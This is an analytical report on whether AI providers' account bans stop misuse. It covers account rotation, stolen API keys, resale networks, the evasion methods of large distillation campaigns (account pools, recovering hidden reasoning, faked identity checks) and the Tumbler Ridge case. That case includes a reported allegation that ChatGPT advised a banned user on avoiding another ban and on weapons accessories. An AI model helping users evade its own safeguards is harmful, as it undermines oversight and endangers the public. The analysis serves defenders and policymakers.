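Some people abandon their accounts before the provider can ban them. OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who used each ChatGPT account for a single conversation about one small improvement, then opened another. Banning an abandoned account prevents nothing by itself. OpenAI still detected the pattern, apparently at an early stage, and had the company hosting the malware remove it, which probably did more to protect victims than the bans did.

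Anthropic also found one person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. Anthropic expects that person to try again, so it has built detections based on how the operation behaved. These could work even if the new accounts have no visible link to the old ones.

When a company bans the accounts it has linked to a group, some may show no sign of misuse. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian team developing software for attack drones, and the team had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Banning such accounts makes sense if the link is correct. But someone linked to a group by mistake can't easily clear their name by pointing to a harmless history, because many accounts that do belong to such groups also look harmless.

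A banned actor may also turn up at another company. OpenAI banned an influence operation it called "A2Z" in 2024, and in early 2025 Anthropic exposed an operation on Claude that OpenAI linked to the same actor. The ban may have displaced the actor to Claude, or the actor may have been using both models all along, as many groups do. For example, a Russian propagandist whom OpenAI banned from ChatGPT had also been using Google's Gemini for images. A group that already uses several models loses less when one provider bans it.

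OpenAI has described one operation that went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help. In October 2025, a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. About two weeks after ChatGPT refused, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found matching posts and images online, which hardly anyone had seen and which did not appear to come from its models.

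This case also shows that a provider can lose information by banning someone immediately. OpenAI learned from the status reports that the campaign had gone ahead. The reports also described a much larger programme of harassment against Chinese dissidents, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. If OpenAI had banned the user when ChatGPT first refused, it would not have seen the later report on Takaichi. But leaving the account open let the user keep getting help with other tasks.

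### How much a ban takes away

The effect of a ban also depends on what the model was contributing. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had found no evidence of its models giving attackers new offensive capabilities. The hackers it banned mostly wanted to write phishing emails and fix code faster. OpenAI had earlier described the ScopeCreep malware as "not particularly novel". In February 2026, it added that AI-written content didn't appear to decide whether propaganda succeeded. One user generated seven posts from a single prompt. The six that OpenAI traced had between 57 and more than 150,000 views each, probably because the accounts that posted them had very different numbers of followers.

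These findings suggest that many banned actors could have continued without ChatGPT, though more slowly. The same applies to two Chinese campaigns described in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). Both attracted little or no attention before OpenAI banned the accounts behind them, so the bans probably prevented little harm. The operators in one campaign also expected social networks to remove their accounts and planned to keep spare ones.

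Soon after OpenAI's October findings, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported a more serious change in hacking, with attackers using new kinds of malware that rely on AI to change their behaviour while running. The February 2026 edition found that AI was making attackers more productive at research, deception and writing malware. By May, the group was describing AI use by attackers on an "industrial scale". According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, Microsoft similarly reported in March that attackers, including North Korean groups, were building AI into their operations.

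Google also reported that, for the first time, it had identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the exploit first. That discovery would have helped whether or not anyone banned the attacker's account.

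In September 2026, Anthropic still said that none of the hacking operations in its report depended on an entirely new technique. But one person could now do more work than before. A lone French-speaking activist gained internal access to at least 14 political and media organisations, and the consultant in Mali did work that would normally need a team of engineers. Losing the model could set such people back a long way if they can't replace it, even if they learn nothing secret from it.

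Some banned actors can turn to another model. A Chinese researcher who used Claude to build software for suppressing air defences was also running a separate model on an internal network. But the people running the virologists' platform worked hard to regain access to Claude even though other models were available. OpenAI couldn't explain why the operators of the two Chinese campaigns had chosen American AI over Chinese models. This suggests that banned actors see a real difference between models, so pushing them to a weaker one may reduce the harm they can do.

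### What other companies learn from a ban

Companies also share leads from these investigations with one another. A tip from OpenAI about banned users returning to its own platform led Anthropic to an account producing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics. Outside researchers who study the Wagner mercenary group led Anthropic to a Russian propagandist working in the Central African Republic. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that a lead from WhatsApp exposed a Cambodian network running romance, investment and gambling scams. OpenAI banned the network's accounts, passed information to other companies and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the scammers to return.

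Cooperation between companies can reach parts of an operation that a ban on an AI account can't. OpenAI began investigating a Russian influence campaign in Africa after a lead from Meta, and Meta removed the campaign's Facebook pages. Publishing cases also helps, since OpenAI recognised the A2Z actor from what Anthropic had written. However, most of these benefits come from the investigation, and a company could share its findings without banning anyone. An actor may even take the ban as a warning to change methods.

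Investigators can also use what they learn to improve the safeguards that apply to everyone. OpenAI says in the June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that every operation it disrupts helps it refine its defences. Google (2026) says it disabled attackers' accounts and strengthened Gemini against misuse. Anthropic used its study of 832 accounts to help design safeguards that block some malware development and large-scale data theft on its most capable models, and it has since added classifiers for explosives and weapons development. A better classifier can stop a banned person who returns under a new name, or someone the company has never investigated. But the companies don't report how many attacks these changes have stopped, or how many more legitimate requests the new classifiers block.

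Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports what share of the actors in its case studies returned, how soon they returned, or how many finished their projects elsewhere. The chikungunya case comes closest to a proper follow-up, because Anthropic kept watching the platform for weeks and found that the ban had mostly failed. However, a case involving one persistent operator with paying customers doesn't show how well bans work on other actors.

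OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could use the information they already share to look for each other's banned groups, then report how many had reappeared and where. They would still miss groups that had switched to running a model on their own computers, as Mali's intelligence service had done, because no provider can see how those models are used.

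## Stolen keys, resold access and networks of fake accounts

Banning an account hurts its owner, who may not be the person misusing the model. If a hacker is using an API key stolen from a business, revoking the key cuts off the business too, and the hacker may have other keys. A reseller may be passing requests from hundreds of customers through accounts it controls. If the provider bans one of those accounts, the reseller can move the abusive customer to another, and the provider may never learn who that customer was.

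### Stolen keys

Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group stole AI keys during several of their break-ins. Anthropic reports that they used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. They broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued attacking a nonprofit they had already breached. One of the hackers also kept working on an online shop for stolen payment cards. The group could take over a victim's systems within hours, so three weeks was enough time for many attacks. Anthropic doesn't say whether it noticed the theft itself or heard about it from the key's owner.

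Some owners learn from their bill that a key has been stolen. TechRadar describes a solo developer who revoked a stolen Gemini key within minutes of a billing alert, but the charges had already reached $15,400 because Google Cloud's billing data lagged behind actual use. A Japanese company faced about $128,000 in unauthorised charges, and a small team in Mexico was charged $82,314 in 48 hours, about 455 times its usual spending. Techzine reports that, in what appears to be the Mexican case, Google replied that customers are responsible for protecting their keys (*Misused Gemini API key results in sky-high AI costs for startup*).

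These thefts were noticed because the thieves used so much. A hacker who needs only a few hundred requests a day could hide among a large company's normal traffic without noticeably raising its bill. The provider would then have to detect the theft from the content of the requests.

A provider that revokes a key as soon as it suspects theft limits the damage but may take the owner's product offline. If it contacts the owner first, the thief can keep using the key in the meantime. Owners face the same problem, and GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) says that development teams leave exposed credentials in place because replacing them could cause an outage.

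### How long leaked keys keep working

Many keys leak because developers accidentally publish them. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched about 10 million websites and found 1,748 working credentials for 14 services, including 181 for OpenAI. The credentials had been exposed for 12 months on average. After the researchers emailed the affected organisations, about half of the credentials disappeared within two weeks, which suggests many owners hadn't known about the leak.

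The 12-month average probably overstates how long a typical leaked key works, because a search on a single date is much more likely to find a key that stays live for a year than one that its owner revokes the next day. The researchers also found 856 apparent OpenAI keys that no longer worked. They concluded that such keys had generally been revoked or replaced, but they couldn't tell whether a thief had used them first.

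GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, counted 1,275,105 credentials for AI services that developers exposed in public code in 2025, 81% more than the year before. The company also retested credentials of all kinds that had worked in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026, as did 77% of those from 2025 (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). If the two groups are comparable, most owners who don't replace a leaked credential in the first year still haven't three years later.

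A provider can revoke a published key before anyone misuses it. Demir and colleagues note that Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure already disable publicly leaked keys or notify their owners. This wouldn't help with keys that hackers take from a company's private systems, as the ShinyHunters affiliates did.

### Microsoft's lawsuit against a reseller

In late July 2024, Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through Azure, discovered that someone was using its customers' keys to generate illicit content. The keys had come from public websites, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. Microsoft sued ten unnamed people that December over the resale of stolen access.

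Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group the company calls Storm-2139. Its members weakened AI models' safeguards and resold access to people who made sexual images, including nonconsensual images of celebrities. A court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. Two months after suing, Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations.

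Microsoft says the case had a "powerful deterrent impact" on the group. Its evidence is that members speculated about who would be named, blamed one another and sent tips to Microsoft's lawyers. Others posted the lawyers' personal information online. The members were alarmed, but Microsoft doesn't say how many stopped. One tip claimed that a service selling the access had more than 3,500 users, and nothing is known about where those users went.

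The lawsuit still did more than revoking keys could, since it took away part of the sellers' infrastructure and publicly named some of them. But it took five months to file, and a court in Virginia may have little power over a defendant in Iran.

### Resellers

The largest known resale market serves people in China, where Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their models. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, describes "transfer stations", intermediaries that sell access to Claude for as little as 10% of the official price. Their customers include students, professors, software developers and hobbyists. Different businesses supply the accounts, run the service and find the customers, so if a provider shuts one down, the others can keep going. Qian, who relied partly on informal conversations, says the suppliers can set up a new service within hours of a ban.

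Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The network mixed requests from companies copying Claude with those of unrelated customers, which made the copying harder to detect.

Even when a reseller is honest, the provider often can't tell the reseller's customers apart. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested five free software packages that businesses use to pass on requests to AI models. None gave each customer a separate credential with the provider by default. Anthropic limits an organisation to 100 workspaces, which keep customers' data apart, so a reseller with more than 100 customers has to put some of them in the same workspace. The safety identifiers that OpenAI recommends would help, but only if the reseller sends them honestly.

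Some resale customers do serious harm. The studio behind the fake dating profiles got most of its Claude accounts through Chinese resale networks. When Anthropic bans one of a network's accounts, the network may move the studio and any students who share that account to another one without their noticing.

Resellers were still operating in November 2026, when Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested 20 services selling access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both (*What the Middleman Delivers*, 2026). Ten advertised prices below the official ones. The researchers chose services that had English websites and accepted cards or PayPal, so the sample doesn't represent the Chinese market. Some of the sellers may also have had permission to resell.

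### Why cheap accounts make bans weak

In July 2026, one service was selling Claude at 5% to 15% of the official price and had 881 registered users, according to Okta's *Free tokens for sale*. The service said it could charge so little because its accounts came with free introductory credit, such as the credit Amazon gives new cloud customers. Amazon offered up to $200 per customer, which would sell for $10 to $30 at the service's prices. If that explanation is true, the service must pay less than that for each account.

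Suppose a reseller pays $2 for an account with $100 of credit and sells the credit at 10% of its value. If customers use all the credit before the provider bans the account, the reseller takes in $10 and makes a profit of $8. If the provider bans the account when half the credit is gone, the reseller takes in $5 and still makes $3. The reseller loses money only if the provider bans the account before customers have used $20 of the credit.

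If the account cost $12, the reseller would lose money even if the provider never banned it. Making new accounts more expensive can therefore work better than banning old ones faster. However, Qian reports that some resellers also make money by secretly substituting cheaper models or selling customers' conversations, so they could afford to pay more for accounts.

Reliable account prices are hard to find. One seller offered Okta's researchers an account with an AI video company for $40, but he had a history of cheating customers. Okta, which sells software to prevent fraudulent sign-ups, also recorded more than 105,000 automated attempts to register with that company in a single month, according to its *Inside the underground market for AI access*. Okta doesn't say how many attempts succeeded, but bots clearly make each attempt very cheap.

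### What happened after Anthropic banned distillers

Illicit distillation provides some of the best evidence on displacement, because Anthropic kept tracking several companies after it acted against them. These are Anthropic's figures for 2026.

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | More than 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
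| Moonshot | May–July | More than 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day campaign |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

Anthropic says it has "high confidence" that these companies were responsible. But it competes with them, and its report includes no response from any of them.

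Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. At its peak, the campaign used more than 3,500 accounts for almost 3 million exchanges a day. Banning one average account would have removed less than 0.03% of that traffic. Even banning thousands at once seems to have caused only a short interruption, though Anthropic doesn't say how much the move cost Alibaba. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so one ban could affect several companies.

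Public accusations don't seem to have worked much better. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other companies in February (Fortune, 2026). In two weeks of July, it attributed 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek, about three-quarters of what it had attributed to all three companies in February. Anthropic may have become better at recognising DeepSeek's traffic, but DeepSeek evidently hadn't stopped. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) dates Anthropic's public accusation against Alibaba to late June. Anthropic's count for Alibaba runs into July, so that campaign may also have continued after the accusation.

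A campaign is harder for a provider to spot when its requests are spread across more accounts. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or between five and six a day from each, which is fewer than many ordinary users send. Zhipu's 273 accounts handled about 770,000 exchanges, apparently in the same ten days, or about 280 a day each. A limit on each account's activity might catch Zhipu, but it would miss Moonshot unless the provider could link the accounts.

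Zhipu also moved between models. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's researchers tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable but gave up when Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. They then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged both less well protected. Like the virologists' platform, Zhipu seems to have moved because of the model's safeguards rather than a ban. Fable's safeguards couldn't stop Zhipu from copying similar abilities from other models.

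Some companies didn't need their own Claude accounts to obtain conversations with Claude. Anthropic says SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations from data vendors. It also says MiniMax used a shell company to set up a resale service, apparently to collect conversations from the service's customers. Banning the accounts involved can stop new conversations but can't recover those a company has already saved.

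Other people used Claude without knowing it. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers. The forwarded material included Chinese police records and passwords for a Russian government database. Banning the accounts would not have cut these customers off from AI, because they would presumably have gone back to getting answers from the model they thought they were using.

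### How providers have responded

Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can ban them together. This should be more effective than banning them one at a time, but Alibaba's second pool of accounts shows that the approach still depends on finding every account. Anthropic has not published figures on how long organisations stay away after such a ban.

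Providers can also make stolen answers less useful. A model's reasoning, the working it writes out before it answers, is especially valuable for training a rival model, so Claude now shows a summary instead. This reduces what a distiller gains from every account, including those the provider hasn't found. But Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek both found ways to recover the full reasoning. Another company tested more than 12,000 requests, most of which failed, and used the successful ones to launch a larger campaign.

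Anthropic has since restricted how new API customers can edit earlier parts of a conversation, but it hasn't said how well this works. The restriction applies to honest developers too, and researchers who want to study how Claude reaches its answers also see only a summary of its reasoning.

Identity checks are meant to make new accounts harder to get. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government ID and a live selfie, which are checked by an outside company, Persona. By September, signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country could trigger a check, and Anthropic banned accounts that failed it.

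The checks did not stop large-scale distillation, since all of the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu in the table came after April. Anthropic checked only some users, so the checks may still have prevented further distillation. The service Okta studied in July charged 5% to 15% of the official price, about the same as Qian found in the spring. Prices would probably have risen if the checks had made accounts scarce. However, that service apparently relied on accounts with cloud companies, which may not have been subject to Anthropic's checks, so prices for access through Anthropic's own accounts could have risen.

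Qian reports that resellers can pass identity checks with faked documents or by recruiting real people in poorer countries. As a precedent, she cites iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya that sold for less than $30 on a black market around the digital identity project Worldcoin. Criminals could later use these people's identities for financial fraud and leave them to face the legal consequences.

### What the controls cost honest users

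An identity check makes an honest user give a photo of their face and an official document to a company they may know nothing about. Passing the check may not help someone in an unsupported country. A student in Shanghai can prove who she is and still lose her account because of where she lives. Some Russian users described something similar in October. According to Okta, Anthropic had also built a system to look for account abuse in Asian time zones, but said it would remove the system because it had developed other ways to detect abuse.

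People who can't get official access often turn to resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 92 research projects that used AI models through an API, all from two 2024 conferences, and found that 21 had used at least one unofficial service. A wider search found 17 such services in 187 papers, mostly by researchers in places such as China where access is restricted. These counts include only papers whose published code revealed the service, so the true number is probably higher.

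Resellers can see everything their customers send. Anthropic says some resellers save these conversations and sell them to AI companies. A researcher who uses a reseller to keep her identity from Anthropic may expose her unpublished work to people she knows even less about.

A researcher who uses an unofficial service may also be studying the wrong model. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 models offered by three of these services, and 11 failed a check of whether they were what the seller claimed. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of questions correctly on a medical exam through Google's API, but only about 37% through the unofficial services. On safety tests, some unofficial versions gave less harmful answers than the official models, while others scored almost twice as high for harmfulness. A researcher could therefore report a dangerous flaw that the real model doesn't have, or miss one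 in the real model.

Wu and colleagues found similar problems in late 2026. Seven of the ten cheaper services gave measurably different answers from the official version for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few services, this gap could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Five services also reported using thousands more tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) than the official API did for identical requests. The researchers confirmed that one of the five charged customers for the extra tokens.

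Four of the 17 reselling services that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by the time they published. Anyone who tries to repeat an experiment that used one of those four can't find out which model produced the original results.

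## A banned user who returned: the Tumbler Ridge case

A banned individual needs only one new account to continue, whereas resellers need thousands. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a teenager in British Columbia whose ChatGPT conversations described gun violence. She opened a second account, and in February 2026 she killed eight people. The case is unusually well documented, although most of the evidence about OpenAI's decisions comes from OpenAI or from people suing it.

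### From the ban to the attack

OpenAI's fullest account is a letter dated 26 February 2026 from O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. According to the letter, an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then examined it to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but told nobody outside the company, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

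Employees apparently disagreed about the decision. About a dozen reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the police, according to press reports relayed in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an advertisement by Edelson PC, the law firm that now represents the victims and their families.

On 10 February 2026, the user, by then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in the small town of Tumbler Ridge. She then killed five children and an educator at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) two days later, according to Mother Jones (2026), an American magazine. OpenAI discovered her second account only after her name became public, and reported it to the police as well.

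### Three separate failures

She got around the ban with a second account. OpenAI already had a system for spotting banned users who open new accounts, including people banned for violence, but it missed her. The company could have caught the second account by linking it to the first or by flagging what she wrote there, as it had in June. OpenAI says it didn't know about the account until after the attack, so it seems neither check worked.

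Later press reports suggest that ChatGPT itself may have helped her stay on the platform. According to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), a September article in Mother Jones alleged that the chatbot had advised her on getting around its safeguards, but the magazine didn't describe its sources. The advice reportedly included tips on avoiding another ban (MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026)). *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a further allegation that ChatGPT helped her with weapons accessories in the months before the attack. If these reports are accurate, keeping her off ChatGPT would have deprived her of some help, though she might have found it elsewhere.

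OpenAI's decision not to call the police was a separate failure, which even a perfectly enforced ban would not have corrected. Newsday reported that the company's threshold for referring a user to police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The attack came eight months after the ban, so the reviewers may have applied the rule correctly in June, by the ordinary meaning of "imminent". If so, the fault lay in the rule, because it excluded someone who was still months from acting.

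The victims' lawyers say instead that OpenAI's experts thought she met the threshold. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports their allegation that the company's investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP, and that the global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision and denied that public relations played any part.

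The ban also could not affect what she did offline, since closing a ChatGPT account doesn't take away a gun or get anyone psychiatric care. Police had already dealt with her several times and apprehended her under the Mental Health Act more than once, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*. They had once taken guns from her home and later returned them, though the authorities say she used other guns in the attack. A source in Canadian law enforcement told Mother Jones that the ban looked like an attempt to limit the company's risk by cutting ties and letting her use another chatbot.

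### Whether a referral would have prevented the attack

Nobody can know whether a report to the police would have prevented the attack. The police would have had to take it seriously, find legal grounds to act, and do something that still made a difference eight months later. They already knew about the user, and their earlier interventions had not stopped her. But they didn't have her June conversations, and OpenAI presumably didn't know about her history with the police. The conversations and that history might have looked more alarming together than either did alone. It is hard to judge how alarming, because nobody had published the conversations by April.

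The effect of the ban is just as uncertain. It may have interrupted her planning for a while or made no difference. OpenAI has not publicly said when she opened the second account, so she could have returned within a day or after months.

The Tumbler Ridge case shows that a person banned over violent content can return to the same provider unnoticed, even when the provider has a system meant to prevent it. A single case can't establish how often this happens. OpenAI found the second account once it had a name to look for, and it has no similar reason to recheck most banned users. The public also learned of the ban only because the user killed people. If OpenAI had banned 1,000 other people for similar conversations and none had later hurt anyone, the public would not have heard of those bans, whether or not they had helped.

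Better bans and referrals would also do nothing about attackers whom a provider overlooks. OpenAI identified an account it believed belonged to the suspect in the fatal April 2025 shooting at Florida State University only after it learned of the attack.

### What OpenAI promised

Canadian ministers met OpenAI's leaders on 24 February and complained that the company had offered no substantial new safety measures, according to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). Two days later, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now report to the police the account it had banned in June. She explained that its criteria had become more flexible because a user may be dangerous without naming a target, a method or a time.

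She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, periodic reviews of the automated systems' sensitivity, and better detection of banned users who return, with priority for the most dangerous. She said ChatGPT would refer people in distress to local support.

The promise about the June account is hard to test without seeing the conversations, and it was easier to make once everyone knew what the user had done. O'Leary says some of the work on the criteria took place "several months ago", so OpenAI may have begun loosening them before the attack. She doesn't say whether OpenAI reviewed accounts it had banned under the old criteria. Such a review might have flagged this account before the attack.

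OpenAI's public wording on police referrals has become firmer. In August 2025, the company said it "may" refer a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. By April 2026, it had dropped the "may". It kept the word "imminent", so referrals depend heavily on how staff interpret that word.

Published figures don't show whether practice has changed. OpenAI received ten emergency requests for user data from governments in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. In the first half of 2026, it received 28. These figures cover only requests that governments made to the company. OpenAI's disclosure page doesn't list how many times it alerted the police about violence, even though O'Leary promised in the letter to be transparent about such reports.

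Some conversations may go unreviewed whatever the threshold. An industry source told Mother Jones that companies rarely look at the chats of business customers, and OpenAI has more than nine million ChatGPT users on business plans. A threat-assessment specialist, who judges whether people are likely to turn violent, described half a dozen recent chatbot cases and said most involved a risk of violence at corporate workplaces.

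### Lawsuits and legislation

In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (DW). Families of seven victims sued that month, and 30 people who were at the shooting sued in September. The families are seeking damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to stop people banned for discussing violence from opening new accounts, notify the police when its systems flag a risk of real-world harm, and accept independent monitoring (KRDO).

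The Canadian government asked an expert panel whether companies should have to report imminent threats, according to The Logic, a Canadian news outlet. Bill C-34, which the government introduced on 10 June, does not require such reports. The text published by the Parliament of Canada would require a chatbot to break off the conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. A user who described violent scenarios without stating an intention might never trigger this requirement.

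Companies would also have to disclose their criteria for notifying the police, "if any", and how many notifications they make. These disclosures would supply the missing referral count and make it possible to compare companies' thresholds. But the bill's division on chatbots does not require companies to call the police or keep banned users out, and a company with no referral criteria could apparently comply by saying it has none.

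By late August, the bill had not advanced beyond first reading (Parliament of Canada, 2026). After the September reports about the shooter's chats, British Columbia's attorney general asked for a Criminal Code change to hold AI to account (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant C-34 or a new law (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

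### Where to set the threshold

The argument for referring more people is that usually only the company can read a conversation with a chatbot, whereas friends and strangers can report a threatening post on social media. The company knows almost nothing about the user's life. Threat-assessment teams can ask schools, families and police about it, but only if someone alerts them. One American specialist told Mother Jones that organisations often talk themselves out of making a report because they fear it will turn out to be wrong. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the case shows the risk of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats.

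The first objection is privacy, since people tell chatbots things they would never post. In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, Geist (2026) opposes using a law of that kind to govern chatbots. In an opinion piece for the Epoch Times, Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal group, argues that even the bill's milder duties would push companies to monitor more and to send harmless people's chats to the police. OpenAI already scans conversations automatically, so the larger change for its users would be that police could receive private messages they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain.

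The other main objection is false alarms, which are hard to avoid, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot and ten of them are planning an attack. Under a strict threshold, the company's software and reviewers together refer five of the attackers and one in 200,000 of the other users, or about 50 people. Under a looser threshold, they refer nine of the attackers but also one in 10,000 of the other users, or about 1,000 people.

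| Threshold (all figures invented) | Attackers referred | Harmless people referred | Share of referrals that are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 | 50 | 1 in 11 |
| Loose | 9 | 1,000 | 1 in 112 |

Under the looser threshold, the provider misses only one attacker and correctly clears 99.99% of harmless users, yet more than 99% of the people it reports to the police are harmless. It reports four more attackers than under the stricter threshold, but also 950 more harmless people. If the police stop a quarter of the attackers reported to them, the looser threshold prevents one more attack. Many people would accept 950 unnecessary phone calls to save several lives, but sending armed officers to that many homes could get someone killed.

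The police also lack the capacity for mass reporting, according to a commentator quoted in the Lethbridge Herald (2026). The order sought in the April lawsuits could lead to such reporting if a "flag" by OpenAI's systems included automated flags that no person had checked. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor, told the Canadian radio station 620 CKRM that any legal duty to report would need to be drafted narrowly, and that the resulting standard probably wouldn't differ much from the policy OpenAI says it already had.

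A company could lower its threshold for alerting police only for accounts that reviewers have already banned over violence. This group is far smaller than the full user base and would have included the Tumbler Ridge account. The company could also send doubtful cases to a threat-assessment team first, which might avoid some of the unannounced police visits that OpenAI says can distress young people.

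People may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they think it could report them. Some would lose a place to talk about violent thoughts they never meant to act on, and the company would get fewer warnings. In the invented example, if fear of the police led five of the ten attackers to hide their plans, the company would catch only four or five with the looser threshold, no more than it catches with the strict one when all ten talk freely. Neilson predicts that users will censor themselves but offers no measurement of how many would.

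## What models and experiments say about the cost of a ban

To come back, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did, a banned user has to get another account. If that takes a few minutes, the ban changes little, but if it takes several days, some people will give up. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) includes a mathematical model of this effect.

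### Bans as lost time

Clymer and colleagues wrote the model for AI developers who want to show that their safeguards keep the risk of large-scale harm below a chosen limit. It covers attempts by novices, who have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Novices are more likely to succeed the longer they work on an attempt, and help from an AI model reduces the time they need. Safeguards increase that time because novices have to get past refusals and replace banned accounts.

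| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts per year |
| D | Expected damage from each successful attempt |
| T | Time a novice is willing to spend on an attempt, which varies from person to person |
| f_T(t) | Probability density of T, which describes how common each length of time t is |
| p_none(t) | Chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds without the AI model |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with a model that has no safeguards |
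| p_post(t) | The same chance with a model that has safeguards |
| r | Number of harmful requests the model has answered |
| Q | Number of harmful requests a novice makes per day if there are no safeguards |
| E(r) | Total time he spends getting past safeguards to have r requests answered |

The central equation is:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Without safeguards, a novice needs r/Q days to get r answers. With safeguards, he needs E(r) more days, and under the equation his chance of success is then the same as it would have been at the earlier date without them. If 30 answers take 10 days without safeguards and getting past the safeguards adds 5, he has the same chance of success on day 15 as he would have had on day 10.

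The yearly risk from the safeguarded model depends on how many people keep going for that long:

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt

The integral multiplies the chance of success at each possible length of attempt by how common that length is and adds up the results, which gives the average chance that an attempt succeeds. The risk without the AI model, R_none, comes from the same formula with p_none in place of p_post. (The paper prints p_pre instead of p_none, apparently by mistake.) The harm that the model adds, which Clymer and colleagues call its uplift, is R_post − R_none.

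In this model, a ban reduces harm only by increasing E(r), so that more people run out of patience before they succeed. It can't reduce R_none, the harm people would cause without AI.

### A worked example

Suppose a novice needs answers to 60 harmful requests and can make three a day, so the task takes 20 days without bans. If the provider bans each account after ten harmful requests, the novice needs six accounts, five of them replacements. The task then takes 30 days if each replacement takes two days to get, or 20.5 days if each takes a tenth of a day.

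Suppose also that the time people are willing to spend is exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 days, so many give up early and a few persist for months. Of those who would have finished in 20 days, the share who give up during the extra time is 1 − e^(−extra days/30). This is about 28% if each replacement account takes two days and under 2% if each takes a tenth of a day.

The provider could also ban people sooner. The table shows the share who give up under the same invented assumptions.

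| Harmful requests before each ban | Replacement accounts needed | Give up if each takes 2 days | Give up if each takes 0.1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 28% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 11 | 52% | 3.6% |
| 1 | 59 | 98% | 18% |

A ban after every ten harmful requests stops more people when a new account takes two days to get than a ban after every harmful request does when accounts are easy to get. Faster detection helps much more if the provider has made new accounts hard to get.

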